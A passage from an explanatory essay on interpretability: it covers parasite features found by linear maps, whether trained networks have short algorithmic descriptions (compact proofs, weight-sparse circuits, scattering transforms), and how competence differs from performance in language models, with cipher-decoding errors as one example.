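It isn't clear how common such cases are in language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no example in which a large pretrained model uses a non-linear representation for a variable in an algorithm. Othello-GPT seemed to represent its board non-linearly until other researchers found a linear representation. The circles and helices that models use for numbers fall between linear and non-linear. A linear map can isolate the plane that contains a circle, but the number is encoded as an angle within that plane, so no single direction gives its value.

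### Linear maps can also mislead

A more serious problem is that linear maps can also find algorithms that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a rule that no competent English speaker would follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The rule gives "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are".

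A language model may well represent the subject's gender along one direction and use another direction to control the number of the verb. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model produces a plural verb if the second coordinate is positive. Both nouns are singular, so the second coordinate is −0.5 for each:

man = (−1, −0.5), woman = (1, −0.5)

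Suppose we swap only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal, the direction in which both coordinates increase equally. Moving from "man" to "woman" along the diagonal adds 1 to each coordinate, so "man" becomes (0, 0.5). The second coordinate is now positive and the model produces "are". The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb, although it has only connected two directions that are separate in the model. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

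They found such a feature for this rule in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two dimensions. They also proved that these features exist whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations alone, under stricter conditions. That theorem also limits the benefit of excluding maps that stretch activations, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does in its definition of a representation.

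The second example, carrying, is a more plausible algorithm than the rule about gender. The researchers looked for a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that records whether the last digits of two numbers add up to 10 or more. They could not find it with rotations, but they did with their slightly more flexible map. Changing the variable changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as removing the carry should.

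But removing the two dimensions that the map had found barely lowered the model's accuracy, from 99.1% of sums to 98.8%. Nearly half of all sums of two-digit numbers require a carry, so removing the model's real representation of the carry should have lowered accuracy far more, unless another part of the network compensated. The geometry also looked wrong for a variable that the model uses. When a model uses a variable, as Pythia does for singular and plural subjects, ordinary inputs lie in the regions that produce the corresponding outputs. Here, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer.

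This result affects the argument over how language models add. A researcher who expected carrying, trained this map, and stopped after the interventions succeeded would have reported that Llama carries. The extra checks, removing the dimensions and looking at where ordinary inputs lie, exposed the mistake.

### What would make it a representation?

Another reply is that a network implements an algorithm only if its internal states represent what the algorithm's variables are about. In the same-or-different task, some state of the network would have to mean "these two faces have the same expression". Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for this from earlier work by Harding:

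- The state carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform the task.
- The state can misrepresent the property.

The neurons H₃ and H₄ in the hand-built network meet all three conditions. Their activations are equal exactly when the second pair matches, the output depends on them, and if an intervention makes them unequal when the pair matches, the network gives the wrong answer.

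The condition about use helps most in ruling out parasite features. Llama's activations contain information about whether a sum needs a carry, and the map could connect that information to the answer, but the model doesn't seem to use that connection. The condition also applies to features that researchers find without any algorithm in mind. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that even a proof that a method recovers the same features each time doesn't establish that the model computes with them.

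Still, the conditions don't solve the triviality problem by themselves. Many philosophers think an internal state gets its meaning largely from its causal role, that is, from what produces it and what it affects. These are the roles the algorithm is supposed to describe. If unrestricted maps let a network implement every algorithm for a task, the network will also have states with every corresponding role, and on this view it will represent far too much. To rule algorithms out, an account of representation would need some other source of meaning, such as what the system was trained or selected to do, and no such account is generally accepted.

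Causal abstraction alone also gives us no grounds for saying that a network misrepresents something. Suppose a network follows the same-or-different algorithm except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as matching. A second algorithm with that exception built in describes the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network makes no error. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we need some other reason to prefer the simpler same-or-different algorithm even though it fits less well.

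### Accepting a cheap notion of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result. On their view, a network implements an algorithm if some reversible translation makes the interventions match, and they treat whether the algorithm is a good explanation as a separate question. They argue that anyone interested in manipulating a system has little reason to object, since the translation specifies an intervention for every change the algorithm allows, and each intervention has the predicted effect.

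They test this view on an awkward case, a circuit that computes the answer to the same-or-different task, D₂, in one step from all four objects. The circuit also compares the first two objects and stores the result in a variable, D₁, which nothing else uses. If we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal, B₁ and B₂ always have the right values. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "alike", the second pair must match too.

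To set B₁ to 1 in this circuit, we have to set D₁ to 1 and rewire D₂ so that it depends only on whether the last two objects match. The circuit then behaves exactly as the two-step algorithm requires, so on the minimal view it implements the algorithm. Most people would say it doesn't, because the rewiring added the missing step. Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that the algorithm would be a poor explanation of the circuit, mainly because it may not predict what the circuit does with new kinds of input.

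There is some evidence that new inputs can reveal a bad map. When Sutter and colleagues (2025) trained their complicated maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names, the match largely disappeared. A map that had found a variable for word order should not have depended on the names. Changing the names mattered because the same kind of map had done well on new sentences that reused the old ones.

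Separating implementation from explanation is reasonable, but it makes the word "implements" much weaker than most readers will expect. If almost any capable network implements almost any algorithm for its task, readers learn little from a report that a network implements one of them. Researchers who adopt this minimal notion of implementation should at least say which maps they allowed, because a more specific claim, such as "the network matches this algorithm after a rotation", could have been false.

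The strength of the evidence also depends on whether researchers chose the map before or after they knew what they wanted it to show. The Fourier transform that Nanda and colleagues used is the same whatever the network does. In the Dallas experiment, the replacement model wasn't trained to make Texas and California interchangeable, so the swap could easily have failed. DAS, by contrast, searches for the map that makes the swaps succeed, so success is weaker evidence until researchers test the map on inputs it wasn't trained on and check that the network depends on what the map identifies.

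## How short can a faithful description of a trained network be?

The list of every multiplication and addition that led to a trained network's output is a complete and exactly correct explanation of that output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this the straightforward explanation and point out that it is a formal proof that the given input produces that output.

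For a model with 8 billion weights, the list contains roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. Reading the list for one token would take about 250 years at one line a second. The list for the question about Dallas also doesn't show what the model would have done if the question had been about Oakland.

The list is also perfectly faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker and requires only that the outputs match. The list matches every value, so a good explanation needs something besides faithfulness.

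Ayonrinde and Jaburi think understanding requires compression. They adopt the view that someone understands a series of observations if they have an explanation that is shorter than the observations and lets them reproduce the old ones or predict new ones. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's movements. They add that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

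An algorithm can be short because the same steps cover many inputs. The answers for addition modulo 113 fill a table of 12,769 entries, and the MLP layer of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied has more than 130,000 weights. The algorithm they found has four steps and uses five frequencies, but it leaves out the neurons that didn't fit well and the minor frequencies. Adding these back would make the description more exact but longer.

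How short a description can be depends on how exact it has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". They add that researchers have to choose how to measure precision.

### Most programs have no short algorithm

*Mathematical Informatics* (Seiller, 2026) gives a formal definition of a short algorithm. It represents an algorithm as a diagram of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an operation. A program implements the algorithm if someone could build it by replacing each arrow with a smaller program that performs that arrow's operation.

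A program can implement several algorithms, some coarser than others. One of Seiller's examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 48 and 18, we divide 48 by 18 and get a remainder of 12, divide 18 by 12 and get 6, and divide 12 by 6 and get 0, so the answer is 6. One version of the algorithm has a single arrow for "take the remainder". A more detailed version finds the remainder by repeated subtraction, as in 48 − 18 − 18 = 12. Any program that implements the detailed version also implements the coarser one, but a program that uses long division implements only the coarser one.

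By this definition, the full sequence of a network's matrices is also an algorithm. Seiller thinks this sequence is too detailed to be informative, so he limits the algorithm's length. A program of size n has a succinct algorithm if it implements one of size at most f(n), where f(n)/n approaches zero as n grows, so halving the length of every program is not enough. If f is the square root, a program of a million symbols must implement an algorithm of at most a thousand symbols.

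Seiller then shows that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm approaches zero as programs get larger, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits, but only about 2.1 million of 20 bits or fewer. If each short string describes one program, at most two in a million of the 40-bit programs can have a description half their length or less. The share is even smaller for longer programs.

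The argument depends on each short description leading to only one program. Seiller's definition doesn't guarantee this, because it allows any program to replace an arrow, so an algorithm with one arrow labelled "do everything" would fit every program. When linking the definition to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, Seiller avoids the problem by assuming a fixed procedure for turning algorithms into programs. The triviality theorem for causal abstraction raised much the same difficulty, because an unrestricted translation could perform the whole computation itself.

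Seiller concludes that "generic parameter configurations" should not be expected to have succinct algorithms, but leaves open whether trained networks do. The counting argument can't settle this, because it applies to most possible weight settings and training doesn't pick weights at random. Trained networks may be exceptions.

The weights of the network that adds modulo 113 are atypical because they have low Kolmogorov complexity. The training program, a rule for generating the sums and the random seed would fit on a few pages, and running them would reproduce the weights. But those pages don't describe how the network adds, so we can't conclude from compressible weights that a network has a short algorithm. A network without such an algorithm would be close to Marr's Type 2 case.

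### Staying close to a known algorithm

Another approach is to start with a short algorithm and let training change it only a little. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, tried this on images of textures. As with Tracr, they start with a network whose weights carry out a known procedure, but they then train it on real data.

Their procedure, the scattering transform, passes small wave-like filters called wavelets over an image, each tuned to a particular scale and orientation. It keeps only the strength of each response, may apply further wavelets to the result, and then averages over the image. The averages record, for example, how much fine diagonal striping the image contains. A linear classifier uses them to name the texture.

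Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on labelled images, in some runs penalizing the squared distance between the new and original weights. They proved an upper limit on the gap between the network's errors on training images and on new images, provided the network is stable enough under small changes to its weights. The limit rises with the distance the weights may move and falls with the square root of the number of training images.

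The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly after training on all the available data.

| Dataset | Scattering transform, unchanged | Fine-tuned, strong penalty | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Same architecture, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 35.4 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 34.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| MinC-2500 (materials) | 40.6 | 50.0 | 57.2 | 55.4 |
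| SuroTex (textures) | 94.6 | 97.6 | 98.9 | 98.8 |

On every dataset, the network did better when training could move it further from the algorithm. The difference was largest on MinC-2500, whose images are the least like textures. There, another design that kept the wavelets fixed and added trained layers did better still, at 69.6%. The known algorithm helped most when data was scarce. With 0.5% of the EuroSAT training images, the fine-tuned network got 64.8% right, compared with 45.4% when trained from a random start and 27.8% for the unchanged transform.

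Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned filters were still wavelets, whose values must average zero. The filters of the randomly initialized network clearly did not meet this condition. The typical fine-tuned filter had an average much closer to zero, though the worst ones drifted away from it as the training data grew. With the strong penalty, the filters' orientations, frequencies and widths hardly changed.

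These results are encouraging, but weights that stay close to a short algorithm don't necessarily have a short description. Listing millions of tiny changes takes about as much space as listing millions of large ones. A more direct test would replace every fine-tuned filter with the nearest true wavelet and measure how much accuracy remained. If most of the accuracy remained, a short list of wavelets would describe the filters well.

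### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure the length and accuracy of an explanation together by using it to prove that a network gives the right answer at least a certain share of the time. A good explanation lets them skip many of the cases they would otherwise have to check.

They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layer. On average, the networks are right 99.92% of the time.

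The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. At that ratio, in the sequence 40, 41, 40, 40, the 41 gets 3.4 shares of attention and the three 40s get 3 in total. If the ratio were below 3, the 40s would get more attention than the 41, which is the right answer.

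The longest proof needs no explanation. It runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences and counts the right answers.

A much shorter proof uses the network's structure and the fact that the order of the numbers barely matters. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. For example, if the network is right on 5, 5, 60, 20 and on 12, 12, 60, 20, as well as on a few similar sequences, it must also be right on 5, 12, 60, 20.

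Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation. Attention depends mainly on a number's size, so the researchers can treat all sufficiently small numbers together instead of checking each one.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
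| Treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first shortening reduces the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The second reduces it by only another factor of sixteen and loses 25 points.

The guarantee falls because the researchers have to allow for the unexplained parts of the network taking whichever values would do the most damage. Most interpretability experiments replace those parts with average values instead.

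More understanding can improve the guarantee without making the proof longer. Some parts of the network barely depend on one of their inputs, and using this fact raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of calculations. The guarantees also tended to be higher when the explanation was more faithful, which was the case for networks whose attention depended more purely on size. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, recommends this method for judging explanations that researchers found in other ways.

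The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. They could approximate each of the network's weight matrices with a small error. The actual errors stayed small when the matrices were multiplied, but the researchers couldn't explain why, so they had to assume in their proofs that the errors reinforced each other. For comparison, a hundred random errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but in the worst case to 100. In the proofs, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

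Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. Yip and colleagues had a similar problem with modular addition, where the error limit they could guarantee was far above the errors they measured. One possible solution is to replace worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

The description "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is very short and seems correct, but checking that it accounts for even 70% of the network's answers takes about two million calculations. A short explanation can therefore take a lot of computation to verify. The method also requires a precise definition of a right answer, which exists for picking the largest number but not for most of what a language model writes.

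### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can also train networks to have shorter descriptions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

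They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

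The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The weakness of this procedure is that the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket in 10 tokens would give.

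Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They could also make it add an extra bracket to a simple list by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. Long nested lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. The short description is useful here because the researchers could use it to predict mistakes they hadn't yet seen.

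The sparse models that contain these small circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both circuit size and prediction, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to build the most capable models this way.

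A small circuit can also be hard to pick out from the rest of the network. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its four main components have. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance.

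*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers individually, which they can't do in dense models. This makes the models easier to read, but a separate explanation for every weight is at least as long as the list of weights. A weight can also play different roles in different circuits.

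In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. If such bridges were accurate enough, a short description of the sparse model would also help explain the dense one.

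Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviour would have very large circuits even under optimistic assumptions. They also say that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues' method doesn't always find the smallest circuit. It left in some nodes that had almost no effect, and they removed these by hand, spending about a day on each circuit they studied closely.

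Checking every possible circuit is usually infeasible. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which gives 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible sets of heads. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many circuit-finding problems are intractable in the worst case. Roughly, this means that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve every instance in a reasonable time as networks grow.

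This result rules out a fast method guaranteed to work on every network, but it doesn't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. Airlines still produce timetables, even though many scheduling problems are intractable in the worst case. A small circuit is also good enough for many purposes, even if it isn't the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites the result and still aims to discover circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

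The result also doesn't imply that circuits are long, since a network may have a very short description that is hard to find. This supports Marr's warning that failing to find a clean theory is weak evidence that none exists. For the same reason, researchers who report the smallest circuit they could find have usually shown only that the smallest circuit is no larger than that.

### Explaining the training code instead

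In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) propose explaining how a network learns rather than what it has learned. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers understand the code and can teach it to students. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, we understand networks best through their architecture, loss and learning rule, and they suggest that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work.

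Some researchers doubt that trained networks have short descriptions, because there is often no short description of how to do the task well. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, and however many rules a player learns, learning more would still help a lot.

Recognising objects also requires many unrelated facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and neither fact follows from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording think most of the information in a working network comes from a world that is too complicated to compress.

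The 100 lines of code are short because they refer to the training data without containing it. The full recipe for a network includes the code, the data and the random starting weights. Together, these determine the finished weights, apart from small differences in how machines round numbers. But in general, the only way to find out what the recipe produces is to run it, which gives back the network we wanted to explain.

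The recipe might still be useful if it let us predict important facts about a network without running it. Networks trained from the same recipe sometimes work alike. All 151 networks trained to pick the largest number use the same method, and the strength of their main attention pattern varies by only about 5%, so conclusions drawn from studying one would have held for the others. For modular addition, researchers have proved that training simple networks produces waves, although the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron uses.

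Other details vary more. He, Wu and colleagues compared ten copies of a language model and found that the number of attention heads needed to carry an answer varied between copies. These examples suggest that a recipe may predict a network's algorithm better than it predicts the implementation. But researchers found the algorithms by studying trained networks, and only then showed that the recipe leads to them.

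The texture experiments show that small differences in a recipe can matter. Two networks with the same architecture were trained on the same SuroTex images, but one started as a scattering transform and the other started at random. Both classified almost 99% of the test images correctly, but only the first kept filters that resembled wavelets. Zhang and colleagues use the term "algorithmic alignment gap" for this kind of problem, where people can design an architecture around an algorithm but the weights it learns may have no clear relation to that algorithm.

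The recipe also doesn't readily predict how a network will behave on unusual inputs. Someone told only to train a sparse transformer on Python would have no reason to expect it to put too few brackets at the end of a long nested list. Dense models make the same mistake, so the cause may be something the two recipes share, and a better theory of training might have predicted it. But Gao and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the circuit.

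Lillicrap and Kording point out that knowing the recipe (the architecture, loss and learning rule) helps people change a system or apply the same ideas elsewhere, while finished weights are useful mainly for the task they already perform. For example, someone who understands weight decay can adjust it so that a network learns to add instead of memorising the sums. Explaining how the trained network adds still requires a description of its circuit.

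Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find a compact way to describe trained networks. They would test such a description by whether people could use it to build a powerful network without training. Tracr can build networks without training for very small programs, but nobody can do this for image recognition or Go.

Their argument also doesn't rule out short descriptions of particular abilities. A network may combine a short procedure with a long list of facts. In the Dallas example, the fifty state capitals can't be compressed much, but the procedure of finding the state and then its capital can be described in a few words. The swap from Texas to California suggests the same procedure works with different facts.

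Lillicrap and Kording similarly separate compact principles from incompressible data, but they look for the principles in how a network learns. Some of the principles may also be in the trained network, in which case some abilities would have shorter descriptions than others. Researchers can briefly state the procedure for finding a capital from the name of a city, whereas knowing what balloons are made of may involve little more than storing the fact.

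## Can competence be separated from performance in a learned system?

A short description of what a network does usually leaves out some of its mistakes. Linguists justify a similar omission with the distinction Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, and performance, what the speaker says and understands. People forget how a sentence began, get distracted and misspeak. A theory of grammar can ignore these lapses if they are caused by memory, attention or circumstance rather than by the speaker's grammar.

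Most people can't follow "The mouse the cat the dog chased scared ran" at first hearing, even though it uses the same rule as "The mouse the cat scared ran", only twice instead of once. A linguist can say that the rule allows both sentences but the longer one overloads memory. If so, people should do better when they can read the sentence and have time to work through it. Without predictions like this, anyone could protect a theory by calling every observation that contradicts it a performance error.

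In the blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, Piccinini argues that competence is not the same as Marr's computational level, although Marr equated the two. Competence includes rules for producing and recognising sentences, whereas Marr's computational level gives only the mapping from inputs to outputs. Two sets of rules that generate the same sentences would therefore be different theories of competence but the same theory at Marr's computational level. The rules need not be the steps a speaker follows, and a theory of those steps is closer to Marr's algorithmic level. Piccinini's account of Marr leaves out why the function suits its task, which Bechtel and Shagrir consider essential, but this omission does not affect the argument about rules.

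The claim that a language model is competent at addition could therefore mean either that the model would give the right sums if nothing interfered, or that it contains rules for adding. Behaviour under good conditions is evidence for the first claim, but establishing the second also requires evidence from inside the model.

### Franks and Patterson

Franks (1995), in *On Explanation in the Cognitive Sciences*, calls explanation that proceeds down through three levels, as Marr's does, a "classical cascade", and argues that it often fails when it starts from a competence theory. Such theories idealise, and the idealisation either prevents the explanation from continuing to the lower levels or lets it continue without explaining cognition.

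Nested sentences can illustrate both outcomes. English grammar sets no limit on nesting, but every brain has limited memory, so no algorithm in a brain computes the whole function the grammar defines, and the cascade is blocked. We could instead describe an algorithm with unlimited memory and an imaginary machine to run it. The cascade would then reach the bottom, but it would explain only an ideal speaker.

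According to Franks (1999) in *Idealizations, competence and explanation*, Patterson replied in 1998 that neither competence nor performance involves idealisation and that they are separate systems. If so, researchers shouldn't apply a single explanation with several levels to both. Franks answers that both involve idealisation and that Patterson draws the boundaries between cognitive systems in the wrong place. Franks adds that even if competence and performance are two levels of one system, the problem returns when someone combines them in an explanation.

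Franks's premise about idealisation seems right for trained networks in most cases. The small network that adds modulo 113 is an exception. It gets almost every sum right, so addition describes its function with hardly any idealisation. The idealisation comes one level down, where the formula with five frequencies leaves out neurons that fit it poorly. GPT-J is a better example of Franks's problem, because an algorithm that adds perfectly would mispredict the model's wrong answers. The helix account helps explain some of those mistakes, but a procedure that makes them doesn't quite compute addition, so a more accurate description of the mechanism matches addition less closely.

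The top level is still useful, because we can state the function a model approximates and measure how far the model departs from it. But we also have to explain the departures, and calling them "performance" doesn't do that.

Whether a network has the separate systems Patterson describes is an empirical question. The modular addition network had them, in a sense, partway through training, when Nanda and colleagues could measure its memorised answers and its general method separately. That is close to the two-part arrangement Clark called "rogue". Researchers would need similar experiments before assuming that a language model has a competence system and something else that interferes with it.

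### Noise without fatigue

A network doesn't get tired or distracted. Given the same weights and input, it computes the same probabilities every time, apart from small rounding differences. Most of the randomness in a chatbot's answers comes afterwards, when a separate sampling program chooses the next token. If the correct answer is "95" and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, a program that draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities will choose something else about one time in ten. Researchers can remove these sampling errors by always taking the most probable token.

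Errors that remain after this are harder to attribute to performance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir's view that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". The paper itself suggests that, if the distinction applies at all, a model's competence is the information in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance is how it answers a prompt.

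*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment by Hu and Frank that supports separating competence from performance. Hu and Frank asked models which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, and this direct comparison often gave better results. A model can favour correct grammar in its predictions and still do badly at answering questions about grammar, just as a fluent speaker may be unable to say what a participle is.

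Probabilities alone can't define competence, though. They also depend on how common the words are, so a model may give a clumsy but familiar sentence a higher probability than a grammatical but strange one. That is why Hu and Frank compared sentences that differ in only one respect. And because probabilities are outputs, a shallow rule could produce the right ones.

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't mention knowledge. In their test, a failure counts against competence if its cause lies in the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. They call any other cause an auxiliary factor. This test is more useful than a list of excuses borrowed from human psychology, because researchers can intervene on the parts of a network.

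### Failures caused by the test

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks how we can tell whether a machine's strange failures reflect a deep or a superficial difference from people. An unfair comparison can make a superficial difference look deep. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people outperformed language models on verbs separated from their subjects by nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no preparation. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

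A model may also have too little computation to show what it can do. Millière and Rathkopf describe a language model that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few passes it preferred "jars", and after more passes it preferred "glow sticks". The weights and the question were the same, so the early error is poor evidence that the model lacked the ability.

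A third example is less convincing. Language models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", where the answer is MNQ, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf treat counting as an auxiliary demand. But even the ordinary puzzle requires working out that E is two places after C, so counting may be part of the ability being tested. A fairer test would number the letters of the shuffled alphabet for the model. If the model then solved the puzzles, that would show counting was the obstacle.

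Researchers tend to make these allowances for people more readily than for machines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes this double standard, in which networks have to be nearly perfect to count as competent while human slips don't matter. Researchers could be consistent either by excusing some of a network's errors too, or by counting human errors if the gap between human competence and performance turns out to be narrower than linguists have assumed.

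### Successes that mislead

A student who cheats can pass a test without understanding the subject. The nearest equivalent for a language model is contamination, where its training text contains the test questions or very similar ones. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, also warn about shallow regularities that happen to correlate with the right answers. For example, a model that matches each verb to the nearest noun will correctly complete "The keys to the cabinets" with "are". Researchers expose this shortcut with "The keys to the cabinet", where the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular.

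Modern models often pass this harder test, and Millière and Buckner cite other evidence that the models do more than match the verb to the nearest noun. Models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs are adjacent still got agreement right when many words came between them, which is evidence that they had not just memorised examples. Erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at agreement, which shows that the model uses that information.

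Millière and Rathkopf say that a network could be competent at addition even if it adds in a way no person does, provided its method is general. They would not call it competent if it relied on a giant table of memorised sums. The table's size and role matter, though. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to look up the last digit of 6 + 9, but children memorise single-digit sums too. A table of whole sums works only for the sums it contains, but a method for adding numbers of any length can use a table of 100 digit pairs as one of its steps.

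### Decoding "chanted" as "changed"

In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Someone who knows the method can decode a dull sentence and a bizarre one equally well.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, predicted that language models would not be so even-handed, because training had shaped them to predict text. They start from Bayes' rule:

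P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

Here the input is the coded text and the output is a possible message. The first factor on the right measures how well the message fits the code, and the second measures how probable the message is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong message, so the second doesn't affect the answer. If a decoder gives some wrong messages a nonzero first factor, a common phrase can score higher than the right message.

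GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when decoding "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons". It wrote "changed" instead of "chanted", which differ by one letter in the cipher (punatrq and punagrq). If a network's estimates favor "chanted" by 50 to 1 based on the coded text, but favor "changed" by 200 to 1 based on the rest of the sentence, the combined odds favor "changed" by 4 to 1.

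The table gives accuracy on several tasks for the most and least probable answers. The last row comes from *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on o1. OpenAI trained o1 to write out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model and task | Probable answers | Improbable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-4, reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
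| GPT-4, swapping "a", "an" and "the" with the word before | 83% | 2% |
| o1, decoding a shift cipher | 92% | 47% |

GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of the task. The shifts that appear most often in web text are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages with these shifts and less than 3% with any other. When given a message about a doctor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The researchers had set the sampling program to remove randomness, so random sampling did not cause these errors.

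These percentages come from models of 2023 and 2024 and are now out of date. o1 had already closed much of the gap between common and rare tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. All the researchers interviewed for the essay acknowledged that negative findings about certain reasoning tasks may not carry over to the newest models. A model that can run code can also run the cipher as a short program that applies the same steps to every message.

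However, the effect could persist even when accuracy is high. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it got 100% right, and when it used the second letters, it got 99.9% right. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter task, which is less common, and measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

### Part of the ability, or in its way?

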